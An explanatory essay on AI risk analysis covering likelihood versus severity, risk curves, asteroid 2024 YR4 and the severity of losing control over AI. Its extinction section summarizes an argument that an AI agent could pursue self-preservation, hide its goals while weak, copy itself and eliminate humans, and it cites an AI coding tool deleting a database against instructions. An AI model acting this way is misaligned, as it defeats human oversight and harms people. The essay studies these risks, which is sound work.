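# Likelihood and severity in AI risk, and why unlikely catastrophes deserve attention

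## Likelihood, severity and risk

Risk analysis is the study of possible harms, such as a dam failing, a new drug damaging the liver or a bank collapsing. For each event, an analyst asks how likely it is and, separately, how bad the consequences would be. A likely event can be mild, like catching a cold this year, while an extremely unlikely one, like a large asteroid striking the Earth this year, could end civilization. Engineers who work on nuclear power and flood defense have treated the two questions separately for decades, and some AI researchers now do the same.

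Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, asked both questions about the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI systems. (Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.) The passage is only a few sentences long, but it contains four claims:

1. Analysts should distinguish the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity.
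2. People tend to think about probable dangers, and may "dismiss events of low probability as unrealistic".
3. An event of low probability and very high severity can be "just as worrying" as a probable one.
4. Loss of human control over AI calls for this kind of attention, because many AI researchers think its severity could extend to human extinction, even though opinions on its probability vary.

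Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the rest. The distinction between likelihood and severity is a matter of definition. Whether people dismiss unlikely dangers is a question for psychologists. "Just as worrying" is a judgment about how to weigh a small chance against a large loss, which philosophers and economists dispute. The claim about AI needs evidence about AI. Someone could agree that people neglect improbable disasters and are wrong to do so, but still think loss of control is too far-fetched to deserve attention.

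It is easy to misread the passage as a concession that loss of control is improbable. Bengio and colleagues don't say that. Elsewhere in the paper they call the severity extreme and the likelihood unknown, and they cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The remark about low probabilities is better read as a fallback: even if the skeptics' low estimates are right, the matter is not closed. (A low probability and an unknown probability are also different things, and an argument that works for one may not work for the other.)

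### Hazard, likelihood, severity

Everyday English uses "risk" for several of these ideas. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, opens with two dictionary definitions, one about exposure to danger and one about the possibility of something unwelcome. It then lists 11 formal definitions from the social sciences, including the probability of a bad outcome and the seriousness of the worst outcome. Two people using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a power station and still disagree about whether it is "high risk".

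A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, whatever the vessel. Crossing in a rowboat carries a great risk, but an ocean liner is a safeguard that makes the risk small. They added that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never eliminate it.

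*Likelihood*, or probability, is the chance that an event happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 1% chance per year, if it stays constant, becomes a 63% chance over a century. *Severity* is how bad the consequences would be if the event happened, whatever its likelihood. Good brakes make a car crash less likely, and a seat belt makes it less severe.

*Risk* takes in both. It consists of the possible harmful scenarios, each taken with its likelihood and its severity.

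Likelihood and severity are separate, but Bengio and colleagues argue that greater AI capability increases both for the risk of a system escaping human control. A system would need considerable skill at such things as cyberattacks and deception to escape at all, so escape becomes more likely as capabilities grow. An escaped system could also do more damage if it were able to design biological weapons or operate robots.

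### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" has two meanings, and Kaplan and Garrick gave each its own name. A *frequency* is a count over repeated trials. If the turbines at a group of similar power plants shut down unexpectedly 30 times in 100 years of combined operation, the frequency is 0.3 per year, and anyone with the logbooks can check it. They use *probability* to mean a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what they know.

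They fixed the meaning of such numbers with a lottery. If someone draws blindfolded from a basket of 1,000 well-mixed coupons, numbered 1 to 1,000, everyone has roughly the same confidence that the coupon's number will be 632 or lower. "Probability 0.632" means that state of confidence. So when someone says that a horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, the listener knows what they mean, even though the race will happen only once.

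A one-off event has no past frequency to look up, so its probability can only be a degree of confidence. A researcher who gives a 10% chance that humanity will lose control of AI this century is as confident of that outcome as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or less from a set numbered 1 to 1,000.

Kaplan and Garrick did not think such figures were arbitrary. In their view, probability depends on what a person knows. They gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called it perfectly safe to reach in, while people who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. But they also held, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability. To the complaint that nobody can use probability without enough data, they replied that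 when data are short, there is nothing else to use. This is fair, within limits. The lottery shows what "10%" means, but it does not establish that 10% is a well-founded figure rather than 1% or 40%.

### Loss of control as a risk

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, defines "loss of control" narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either impossible or extremely costly. An AI system that misbehaves, such as a chatbot that ignores an instruction, does not meet the definition if its operators can then correct it or switch it off.

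For AI systems to undermine human control, they would need both the capability and the propensity to do so, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. The setting affects both likelihood and severity. A customer service chatbot has few ways to escape human control, and few ways to do harm if it did. A system with access to cloud computing, permission to run code and a role in the electricity grid has more ways to do both.

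The *International AI Safety Report* describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity. Experts disagree about both how probable it is and how bad it would be. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The scenarios also differ in scale and speed. A single probability and a single level of damage therefore describe loss of control poorly, and risk analysts have had a better format since 1981.

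### Three questions and a curve

Kaplan and Garrick began from the idea that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*. Each scenario has a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*, measured in deaths, dollars or some other unit of damage. The three together make a triplet, and the risk is the complete set of triplets:

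*R* = {(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), (*s*₂, *p*₂, *x*₂), … , (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ)}

Cross out the probabilities and what remains is the hazard, a list of things that could happen and the damage each would do.

Suppose that a chemical plant has three possible accidents, of which at most one happens in any year. The figures are invented:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability of at least that many deaths |
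|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.1 | 2 | 0.10501 |
| Fire | 0.005 | 30 | 0.00501 |
| Toxic cloud | 0.00001 | 4,000 | 0.00001 |

The rows run from the mildest accident to the worst. Each figure in the last column is the probability of that row's accident plus the probabilities of all the worse accidents below it. Only the toxic cloud kills 4,000 people, so the probability of at least 4,000 deaths is 0.00001. The fire and the cloud each kill at least 30, so the probability of at least 30 deaths is the sum of their probabilities, 0.00501.

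Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a descending staircase. Each scenario is a category (there are small fires and large ones), so Kaplan and Garrick drew a smooth line through the steps and called it the *risk curve*. For any size of loss, the curve gives the probability of a loss at least that large. Its left end gives the probability of any damage at all, and its right end marks the worst damage possible. When the damage is measured in deaths, engineers call the curve an FN curve. According to TU Delft, the nuclear industry introduced such curves in the 1960s, and many other industries now use them to display and limit risks.

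Two refinements bear on AI. The first adds a row for scenarios that nobody has thought of, and the second represents doubt about the risk curve itself. Kaplan and Garrick noted that people always ask how confident an analyst is in a risk curve, so they proposed drawing a family of curves, each for a different level of confidence. The analyst might be 90% confident that losses of a given size or worse occur no more often than one curve indicates, and 50% confident that they occur no more often than a lower curve indicates. The curves would lie close together for car accidents but very far apart for loss of control, and that spread expresses more exactly what "uncertain likelihood" means.

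### What an expected loss leaves out

A common shortcut is to define risk as probability times consequence. For several scenarios, the *expected loss* is the sum of each scenario's probability times its damage. The chemical plant's expected loss is 0.39 deaths a year: 0.2 from leaks, 0.15 from fires and 0.04 from toxic clouds.

Kaplan and Garrick considered it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence. That definition equates an improbable disaster with a probable mishap whenever the products match, and to them these were "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. With many scenarios, the expected loss is the average of the risk curve, but they held that the risk is the curve itself. TU Delft adopts the expected loss as its main definition, but concedes that a single value doesn't show whether the risk comes from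 many small losses or from a few enormous ones.

Consider two hazards:

- Hazard A has a 50% chance each year of killing 20 people.
- Hazard B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10 million people.

Half of 20 is 10, and a millionth of 10 million is also 10. Both have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year.

A and B differ in how far the toll can stray from the average of 10 deaths a year. Under A the toll in any year is either 0 or 20, so it is always within 10 deaths of the average. Under B it is either 0 or 10 million, so it can be millions above the average. The standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, is 10 deaths for A and about 10,000 for B.

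In a person's 80-year life, hazard A strikes about 40 times and kills about 800 people, so the person could estimate both its frequency and its death toll from the newspapers. Hazard B has about a 1 in 12,500 chance of striking even once in those 80 years. Nearly everyone who lives with B dies without having seen it, and many will naturally conclude that it was never real.

Worse, the quiet years are very weak evidence of how large the danger is. If B's true probability were one in a thousand each year instead of one in a million, eighty quiet years would still have a probability of 92%, but the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year instead of 10. A person would notice a thousandfold error in A's probability almost immediately, but would almost certainly never notice one in B's.

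A and B also differ in how easily people could recover. After A, investigators can find the cause, engineers can fix it, and the next year may be safer. B would kill about as many people as live in Sweden. An expected-loss calculation counts these deaths the same as 500,000 separate accidents with 20 deaths each, and adds nothing for the loss of the doctors, officials and suppliers survivors would depend on. If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it.

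A person could still reasonably prefer B, since it offers a 99.99% chance of a century without a death, while A would kill about a thousand people in that time. Averages do become informative when there are enough independent cases. An insurer who covered a million separate hazards like B would see about one strike a year and could budget for it. The risk of human extinction can't be spread across many cases in this way, because there is only one humanity.

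The risk curves for A and B cross. A's curve starts much higher and stops at 20 deaths, while B's starts at a likelihood of one in a million and extends to 10 million deaths. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that when two curves cross, neither risk is simply larger than the other. An analyst can still rank them by deciding how much each level of damage matters and then averaging, but they warned that this loses a great deal of information. They also thought it pointless to call a risk acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, since people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks.

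So whether B is "just as worrying" as A depends on how we weigh the harm. They are equally worrying if every death counts the same, but B is worse if destroying the means of recovery counts as a harm beyond the deaths themselves. In that case, B could be even less likely and still be as worrying as A.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers' estimate of the likelihood that an asteroid would hit the Earth changed greatly, while their estimate of how severe the impact would be stayed the same. A survey telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid, now known as 2024 YR4, on December 27, 2024. Three centers, one in the United States and two in Europe, calculate the chance that such objects will hit the Earth. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, reports that the centers initially put the chance of an impact on December 22, 2032,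 at about 0.05%.

The table shows how the estimates changed from there. The early figures come from Borzych, the February figures mostly from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and the sizes from notices by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers formed on a United Nations recommendation.

| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact in 2032 | Estimated diameter |
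|---|---|---|
| January 21 | 0.55% | 40–90 m |
| January 29 | 1.3% | 40–90 m |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 40–90 m |
| February 19 | 1.5% | 40–90 m |
| February 20 | 0.28% | 40–90 m |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 40–90 m |

The estimated likelihood of a strike fell by a factor of nearly 800 within six days, but the damage expected from a strike did not change. In January, IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) listed probability and damage separately, with blast damage as far as 50 km from the impact site if the asteroid was at the larger end of its size range. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), which withdrew the warning in February, repeated the same size range, which implies the same damage.

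The severity estimate later shifted a little, when astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow the diameter to 53–67 m, which excluded the worst cases. According to NASA's page about the asteroid, an object of 40 to 60 m exploding over a city could shatter windows or cause minor structural damage, while one of 90 m could bring down homes. For comparison, the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 was about 20 m across and injured more than 1,500 people.

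The estimated probability of impact climbed for weeks and then collapsed because astronomers were learning more about the asteroid's orbit, not because the orbit was changing. They knew its position in December 2032 only as a long region of possible locations, which included the Earth. Each new observation shrank the region. ESA (the European Space Agency) explained that as long as the Earth remained inside, it filled a larger share of what was left. Roughly speaking, if the Earth takes up a hundredth of the region and the region then shrinks to a third of its size, the chance of impact triples. Once the Earth falls outside the region, the chance drops to almost nothing.

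This is probability as a degree of belief. "Nature already has settled the question," the astronomer Richard Binzel told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*. The asteroid was going to miss all along, and the 3.1% reflected what astronomers did not yet know. At the peak, on February 18, the three centers estimated 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, according to Borzych, who notes that they evaluate observations somewhat differently.

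The asteroid turning out to be harmless does not show that the 3.1% estimate was wrong. If an estimate of 3% is well founded, about 97 in 100 such alarms will end harmlessly. The January notice to governments had already stated that the probability might rise to a few tens of percent but would more likely drop below 1%.

Astronomers kept tracking 2024 YR4 despite the low probability of impact. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how observers moved to larger telescopes as the asteroid faded, and credit observations from the second half of February with ruling out the impact. Space agencies held off on formal planning for a deflection mission because a few more months of observation would delay a mission only slightly. A 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon remained until further Webb observations in February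 2026 ruled that out too, as ESA reports in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*.

The likelihood and severity of an asteroid impact are unusually easy to estimate separately. Astronomers work out the asteroid's orbit from its positions and its size from its brightness and heat, so they can revise one estimate without changing the other. With AI, a new measurement of what a system can do may change estimates of both likelihood and severity. No one has an equivalent for AI of the orbital calculations, which turn a few more nights of data into a more precise probability.

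### The Torino scale

Astronomers also use the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to tell the public how concerned to be. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, the paper that introduced it, bases an object's level on the probability of a collision and on the object's kinetic energy, a proxy for the damage it would cause. An object can therefore change level when the probability changes, even if its energy stays the same.

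The asteroid 2024 YR4 was at level 1 on the Torino scale by the end of December 2024, a level that some asteroid reaches two or three times a year. In late January, when the probability of impact passed 1%, it rose to level 3, which NASA defines as at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localized destruction. By the end of February it was back at 0.

Levels 3 and 4 have the same probability threshold but differ in the damage a collision would cause, which at level 4 is regional devastation. The asteroid Apophis illustrates the difference. In 2004 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth briefly reached 2.7%, close to the peak for 2024 YR4, but Apophis is about 335 m across, according to Borzych, and so has more than 150 times the volume of 2024 YR4.

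A level on the scale, like an expected loss, combines two quantities into one number and so loses some detail. The chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth more than doubled between January 29 and February 18, but the level stayed at 3 throughout. The level also doesn't reflect the time left before a collision, so the original paper recommended always giving the date with it.

The ranking at the top of the scale is more debatable. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen, in order of increasing damage, while level 7 is for an unprecedented but still uncertain threat of global catastrophe. A rock that is certain to destroy a small area therefore ranks above a much larger one that might devastate the whole planet. This makes some sense for a scale meant for public communication, since people near a certain impact need to know that it is coming, but ranking by expected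 loss could easily reverse the order.

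## How severe a loss of human control could be

Astronomers can use an asteroid's kinetic energy as a rough guide to the damage it would do. Nobody has a comparable measure for loss of control over AI. To judge its severity, we have to assume that people have already lost control of one or more AI systems, set aside how likely that was, and ask what would happen next.

The severity of a loss of human control depends on how many people it harms and how badly it harms each of them. An email assistant that makes 100 million people slightly more anxious affects far more people than an explosion that kills 50, but harms each of them much less. Severity also depends on *persistence*, or how hard the harm is to stop, and *recoverability*, or how much people can get back of what they lost.

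Persistence and recoverability are easy to confuse. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a study for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compare ending a harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, which is a separate job from standing the fallen pieces up again. They add that people may have to stop both the AI system and whatever it has set in motion. If a system had helped release a contagious virus, the epidemic would continue even if engineers switched the system off the same day.

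### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it easily.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

They give two examples of deviation, both from 2025. An AI coding tool wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest. They don't count either case as "loss of control".

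To see what other writers mean by "loss of control", the researchers reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a bad outcome and that fitted at least one of four published definitions of the term. They chose economic damage as a common measure of severity, reasoning that disasters cost more when they hurt more people and last longer. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios were concrete enough for them to estimate that damage.

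They plotted the 12 scenarios on a logarithmic scale from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points. The table covers ten of the scenarios, with positions calculated from their formula.

| Outcome | Basis for the price | Damage | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial institutions | The "billions" in the scenario | $3 billion | 64 |
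| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | One year of extra anxiety treatment in the US | $6.3 billion | 66 |
| AI systems that manage energy cause long blackouts | Three months of partial outages in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| A security system locks out human administrators | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | The COVID-19 pandemic | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
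| People have to shut down an automated economy | Three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | Average of two estimates | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment of which cyberattacks would count as national-level events. All 12 scenarios exceed this threshold. Eight are bounded loss of control, and the other four, all extinction scenarios, are strict loss of control.

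The exercise usefully shows what people have been writing about, but dollars are a poor measure of severity. On this scale, a $3 billion theft is almost two-thirds of the way to human extinction, and a repeat of the Great Depression is nine-tenths of the way. The dollar value assigned to extinction is also close to arbitrary. One of the two estimates values each life at $50,000, for a total of $600 trillion. At $5 million a life, the total would be $60 quadrillion. The other estimate adds up the world's wealth, as if the loss consisted of property. A measure based on property will tend to rank a blackout in a rich country above a famine in a poor one.

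Persistence is measured even less well. Stix and colleagues had no separate data for it, so they used the same dollar figure on both axes of their graph. Every point therefore lies on a single diagonal, and the graph cannot show a harm that is mild but impossible to stop, or one that is devastating but brief. The dollar estimates also sometimes leave out duration. In the original story, the shutdown of the automated economy leads to "decades of economic dislocation", but the estimate covers three years. Stix and colleagues call the estimate extremely conservative and suggest that later researchers might measure health or wellbeing instead.

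"Four out of 12" is also not the chance that a loss of control ends in extinction, because the sample includes only scenarios that authors chose to describe, and extinction is unusually easy to quantify, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether control has to be gone for good

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether it includes losses that people can recover from. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes temporary losses, such as the deleted database. Stix and colleagues argue for a narrower reading, because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is even broader than the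 Code's and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted a situation as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes it clearer that a reversible loss can count, since regaining control need only be extremely costly. Some definitions also make severity a requirement. Scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 described loss of control as a situation that poses "catastrophic and existential risks", so their definition excludes a harmless loss of control.

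The likelihood of losing control also depends on how it is defined. Under the broadest definition, it has already happened many times and was usually a nuisance, while the narrowest includes only terrible outcomes that have never occurred. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore put the probability at 100% and 2% because they are using different definitions.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a scheme for emergency planners that divides incidents mainly by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Even a loss of control that people eventually reversed could be one of the worst disasters in history, because the harm done in regaining control is part of the severity. To contain a hostile system, governments might have to shut down data centers, communication networks or the electricity supply. In the worst class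 of incident, Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher notes that an irreversible loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, although he expects it would leave people permanently in a poorer future than they could otherwise have had. He also argues that preparation can change regaining control from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for example if people keep a physical means of shutting down power supplies. If he is right, whether people can regain control depends on the state of the world as much as on the AI system.

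### Existential catastrophe

Philosophers call the very worst outcomes "existential catastrophes". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers the simplest definition, human extinction, and finds it inadequate. Humanity will die out eventually regardless, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. The definition also omits outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level for the rest of its history, or a dictatorship might use advanced technology to rule the whole world permanently.

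Greaves therefore turns to the *expected value* of humanity's future, which is the average of how good each possible future would be, weighted by its probability. Let *E* be that value as things stand, *E*ᴄ the value if some event C happens, and *E*ₓ the value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*ᴄ > *α* (*E* − *E*ₓ)

where *α* is whatever counts as a large fraction. She suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

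One of her examples is a world dictatorship that people have a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *E* is 100, *E*ₓ is 0, a future under the dictatorship is worth 2, and overthrowing it would restore the value to 100. Then *E*ᴄ is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. The dictatorship has destroyed 97% of the expected value, so it qualifies.

The example is a problem for the philosopher Toby Ord's better-known definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. If "potential" means the best future still possible, the 1% chance leaves it intact. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value. She also considers adding a condition of permanence, which would exclude an immense but brief horror. With that condition, an *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

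Unlike extinction, permanent disempowerment would leave humanity alive but never again able to determine its own future, much as the future of chimpanzees now depends on what humans decide. Stix and colleagues left it out because it was too uncertain to quantify. However, two of their four extinction scenarios come from writers who were discussing disempowerment and regarded extinction as a likely or prominent form of it.

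Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on what life would be like and on what one values. If people lived in misery, it clearly could be. If they lived long, comfortable lives managed by machines, someone who cares only about welfare might see little loss, while someone who cares about self-government would see an enormous one. Greaves allows that, from an impartial point of view, AI systems could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe if the successors were intelligent and sentient. Many people would reject that. She also notes that philosophers dispute how bad premature extinction would be, so a definition alone cannot settle the severity.

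### The argument that it could end in extinction

Bengio and colleagues describe how loss of control could end in human extinction. Companies are building AI agents, which plan and act toward goals with little supervision. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent might come to act to preserve itself even though no developer intended it. Some people might also build such a system on purpose. Humans threaten the system's continued operation because they can switch it off. Even if it has no hatred of humans, the surest way for it to end that threat is to stop depending on people and then prevent them from interfering, in the extreme case by killing everyone.

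A sufficiently capable system could copy itself onto as many computers as it could reach. If it still needed human labor, it could pay people, influence political leaders or hack infrastructure. While it was weaker than its opponents, hiding its goals and cooperating would serve it better than open conflict. Good behavior during that period would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

Bengio and colleagues doubt that people could rely on a deal with such a system, because deals last when both sides benefit or when each can hurt the other. A predator can't survive without its prey, but an invasive species doesn't need the native species it displaces. They consider the invasive species the better comparison, because companies design AI systems to do what humans do. They add that humans are now driving many species to extinction without meaning to.

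The argument makes extinction a possibility to take seriously, but several steps could fail. It assumes that a system would put near-certainty of survival above almost everything else. For a system with a weaker drive to survive, attacking eight billion people could be a worse gamble than tolerating them. People would also remain indispensable until machines could run power stations and chip factories. The comparison with invasive species supports marginalization at least as well as extinction, since Bengio and colleagues say that the native species, if it survives, usually ends up with a diminished role.

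The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems would not necessarily be a catastrophe. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and are almost impossible to eradicate, yet have not caused the internet to collapse.

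The comparison with computer viruses shows that persistence and severity of harm are separate, but it is less reassuring about the systems that worry Bengio. An ordinary virus follows the instructions its programmer wrote, and once security researchers understand it, they can usually write a defense. An AI agent could change its methods in response. Viruses are a good model for a future with many escaped systems only if all of them are weaker than the defenders.

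The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds that researchers have laid out the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". Most of the 40 scenarios surveyed by Stix and colleagues likewise did not describe an outcome concretely enough to estimate the damage. They suggest that extinction scenarios in particular may be scarce because there are too many unknowns to tell a clear story, or because there are not many ways to kill everyone, though only the second reason would be good news. One of the four extinction scenarios they found is very specific: an AI system spreads biological weapons quietly through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. That level of detail does not show that the scenario is feasible.

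### Sudden and gradual paths

The scenarios so far have involved a takeover, with a moment at which humanity loses. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view, and notes that Ord defines a catastrophe as a single decisive event. She argues for a second possibility, which she calls accumulative, where smaller harms from AI weaken society over many years until a shock that it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

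Her illustration is set in 2035. Deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to tell real recordings from fake ones. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and people no longer trust the media or public institutions. Automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with their own crises fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

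Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a health crisis in one region disrupted economies around the world. Interconnection explains why a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because economies reopened. The accumulative path needs another reason why recovery would fail. Her scenario contains a possible one, since a regime with total surveillance might be able to stay in power indefinitely.

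Much of the harm in this story comes from people using AI as they intend, so it isn't a loss of control in the narrow sense. The closest equivalent is what the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls *passive* loss of control. People hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets passive cases aside to focus on systems that actively undermine control, whereas Gruetzemacher includes passive cases as "accidental" losses of control.

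Gradual paths also make it hard to identify the event whose likelihood and severity should be assessed. The cyberattack is the obvious candidate in the 2035 story, but its severity depends mostly on the years before it, since the same attack on a healthier society might cause only a terrible month. Assessing each smaller harm as a separate event doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that ten setbacks each remove a fifth of the expected value that remains. None comes near even the 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe, so someone who assessed them one at a time would find no catastrophe, even though together they leave only about 11% of the original value.

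One definition of existential catastrophe that Greaves considers compares the expected value of the future at two dates. A catastrophe has occurred if a large enough fraction of that value has been lost between them. The catastrophe is then the whole decline, and its likelihood is the probability that the decline passes the threshold by, say, 2100. This definition uses objective chances instead of anyone's beliefs, so it can count a catastrophe that nobody has noticed. That matters because loss of control may be what Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. Greaves leans toward a definition based on evidence instead, because it isn't clear which science should supply the objective chances.

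### How severity and likelihood move together

Greater capability raises both the likelihood and the severity of a loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues argue, and wider access can do the same. Other factors mainly affect one or the other. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army with one that helps to select targets. A malfunction in the second system would be much worse, even if it were no more likely.

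When the two do rise together, multiplying an average likelihood by an average severity gives the wrong expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems will turn out to be either modest or powerful, and that each is equally probable:

| Future | Chance of losing control | Deaths if people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 2% | 10 million |
| Powerful AI | 18% | 990 million |
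| Simple average | 10% | 500 million |

Multiplying the two averages gives an expected loss of 50 million deaths. But the expected loss is 0.2 million deaths in the modest future and 178.2 million in the powerful one, and the average of those is 89.2 million. The shortcut misses 44% of the total. In general, if *L* is the likelihood and *S* the severity,

average of (*L* × *S*) = (average *L*) × (average *S*) + covariance of *L* and *S*

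The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Here it is 39.2 million deaths, which is exactly the gap.

The error comes from the figure of 500 million, which gives the two futures equal weight even though nine out of ten losses of control would happen in the powerful one. If people lose control, the expected toll is 892 million, and 10% of that is the correct 89.2 million. So anyone estimating the severity of a loss of control should picture the kind of AI system that could have escaped, which may be much more capable than the ones they use every day.

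The correlation could also be negative. If operators guarded powerful systems so well that the two likelihoods in the table changed places, the expected loss would be 10.8 million deaths, and the shortcut would overstate it more than fourfold. That would require companies to spend the most on safeguards for the most powerful systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of pressure against such spending, because safeguards can be slow and expensive to develop and companies expect a lasting advantage from deploying early.

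## Estimating the likelihood of an event that has never happened

Permanent loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. Any estimate has to come from something less direct, such as the number of years without a disaster, a comparison with other events, or an argument about how the disaster would unfold.

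Like AI, other fields sometimes require people to estimate risks with little data. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, notes that engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. People who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgment. Price argues that they have to use these when they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing also carries risks.

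### What a clean record shows

Statisticians have a shortcut for events that have not happened yet. Suppose that each of *n* independent trials has the same unknown probability *p* of disaster. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that still fits the record reasonably well, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/*n*. If 300 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the bound is 1%. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

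Suppose that companies have released 300 advanced AI models and never permanently lost control of one. The bound is again 1% per model. That isn't very reassuring, because even a 1% chance adds up over many models.

A worse problem is that the rule treats the next trial as a repeat of the earlier ones. New patients' livers are much like those of earlier patients, but companies build each AI model to do things its predecessors couldn't. Three hundred bicycles can cross a wooden bridge without showing that it will hold a truck. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025, similarly stresses that weak laboratory evidence of danger at one level of capability puts no limit on the danger at a higher one.

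Extinction adds another difficulty, because nobody survives to record it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found this gap in an argument about particle accelerators. The Earth's long survival does not by itself show that the laws of nature make planet-destroying disasters rare, because even in a universe where planets often perish, every observer lives on one that has survived.

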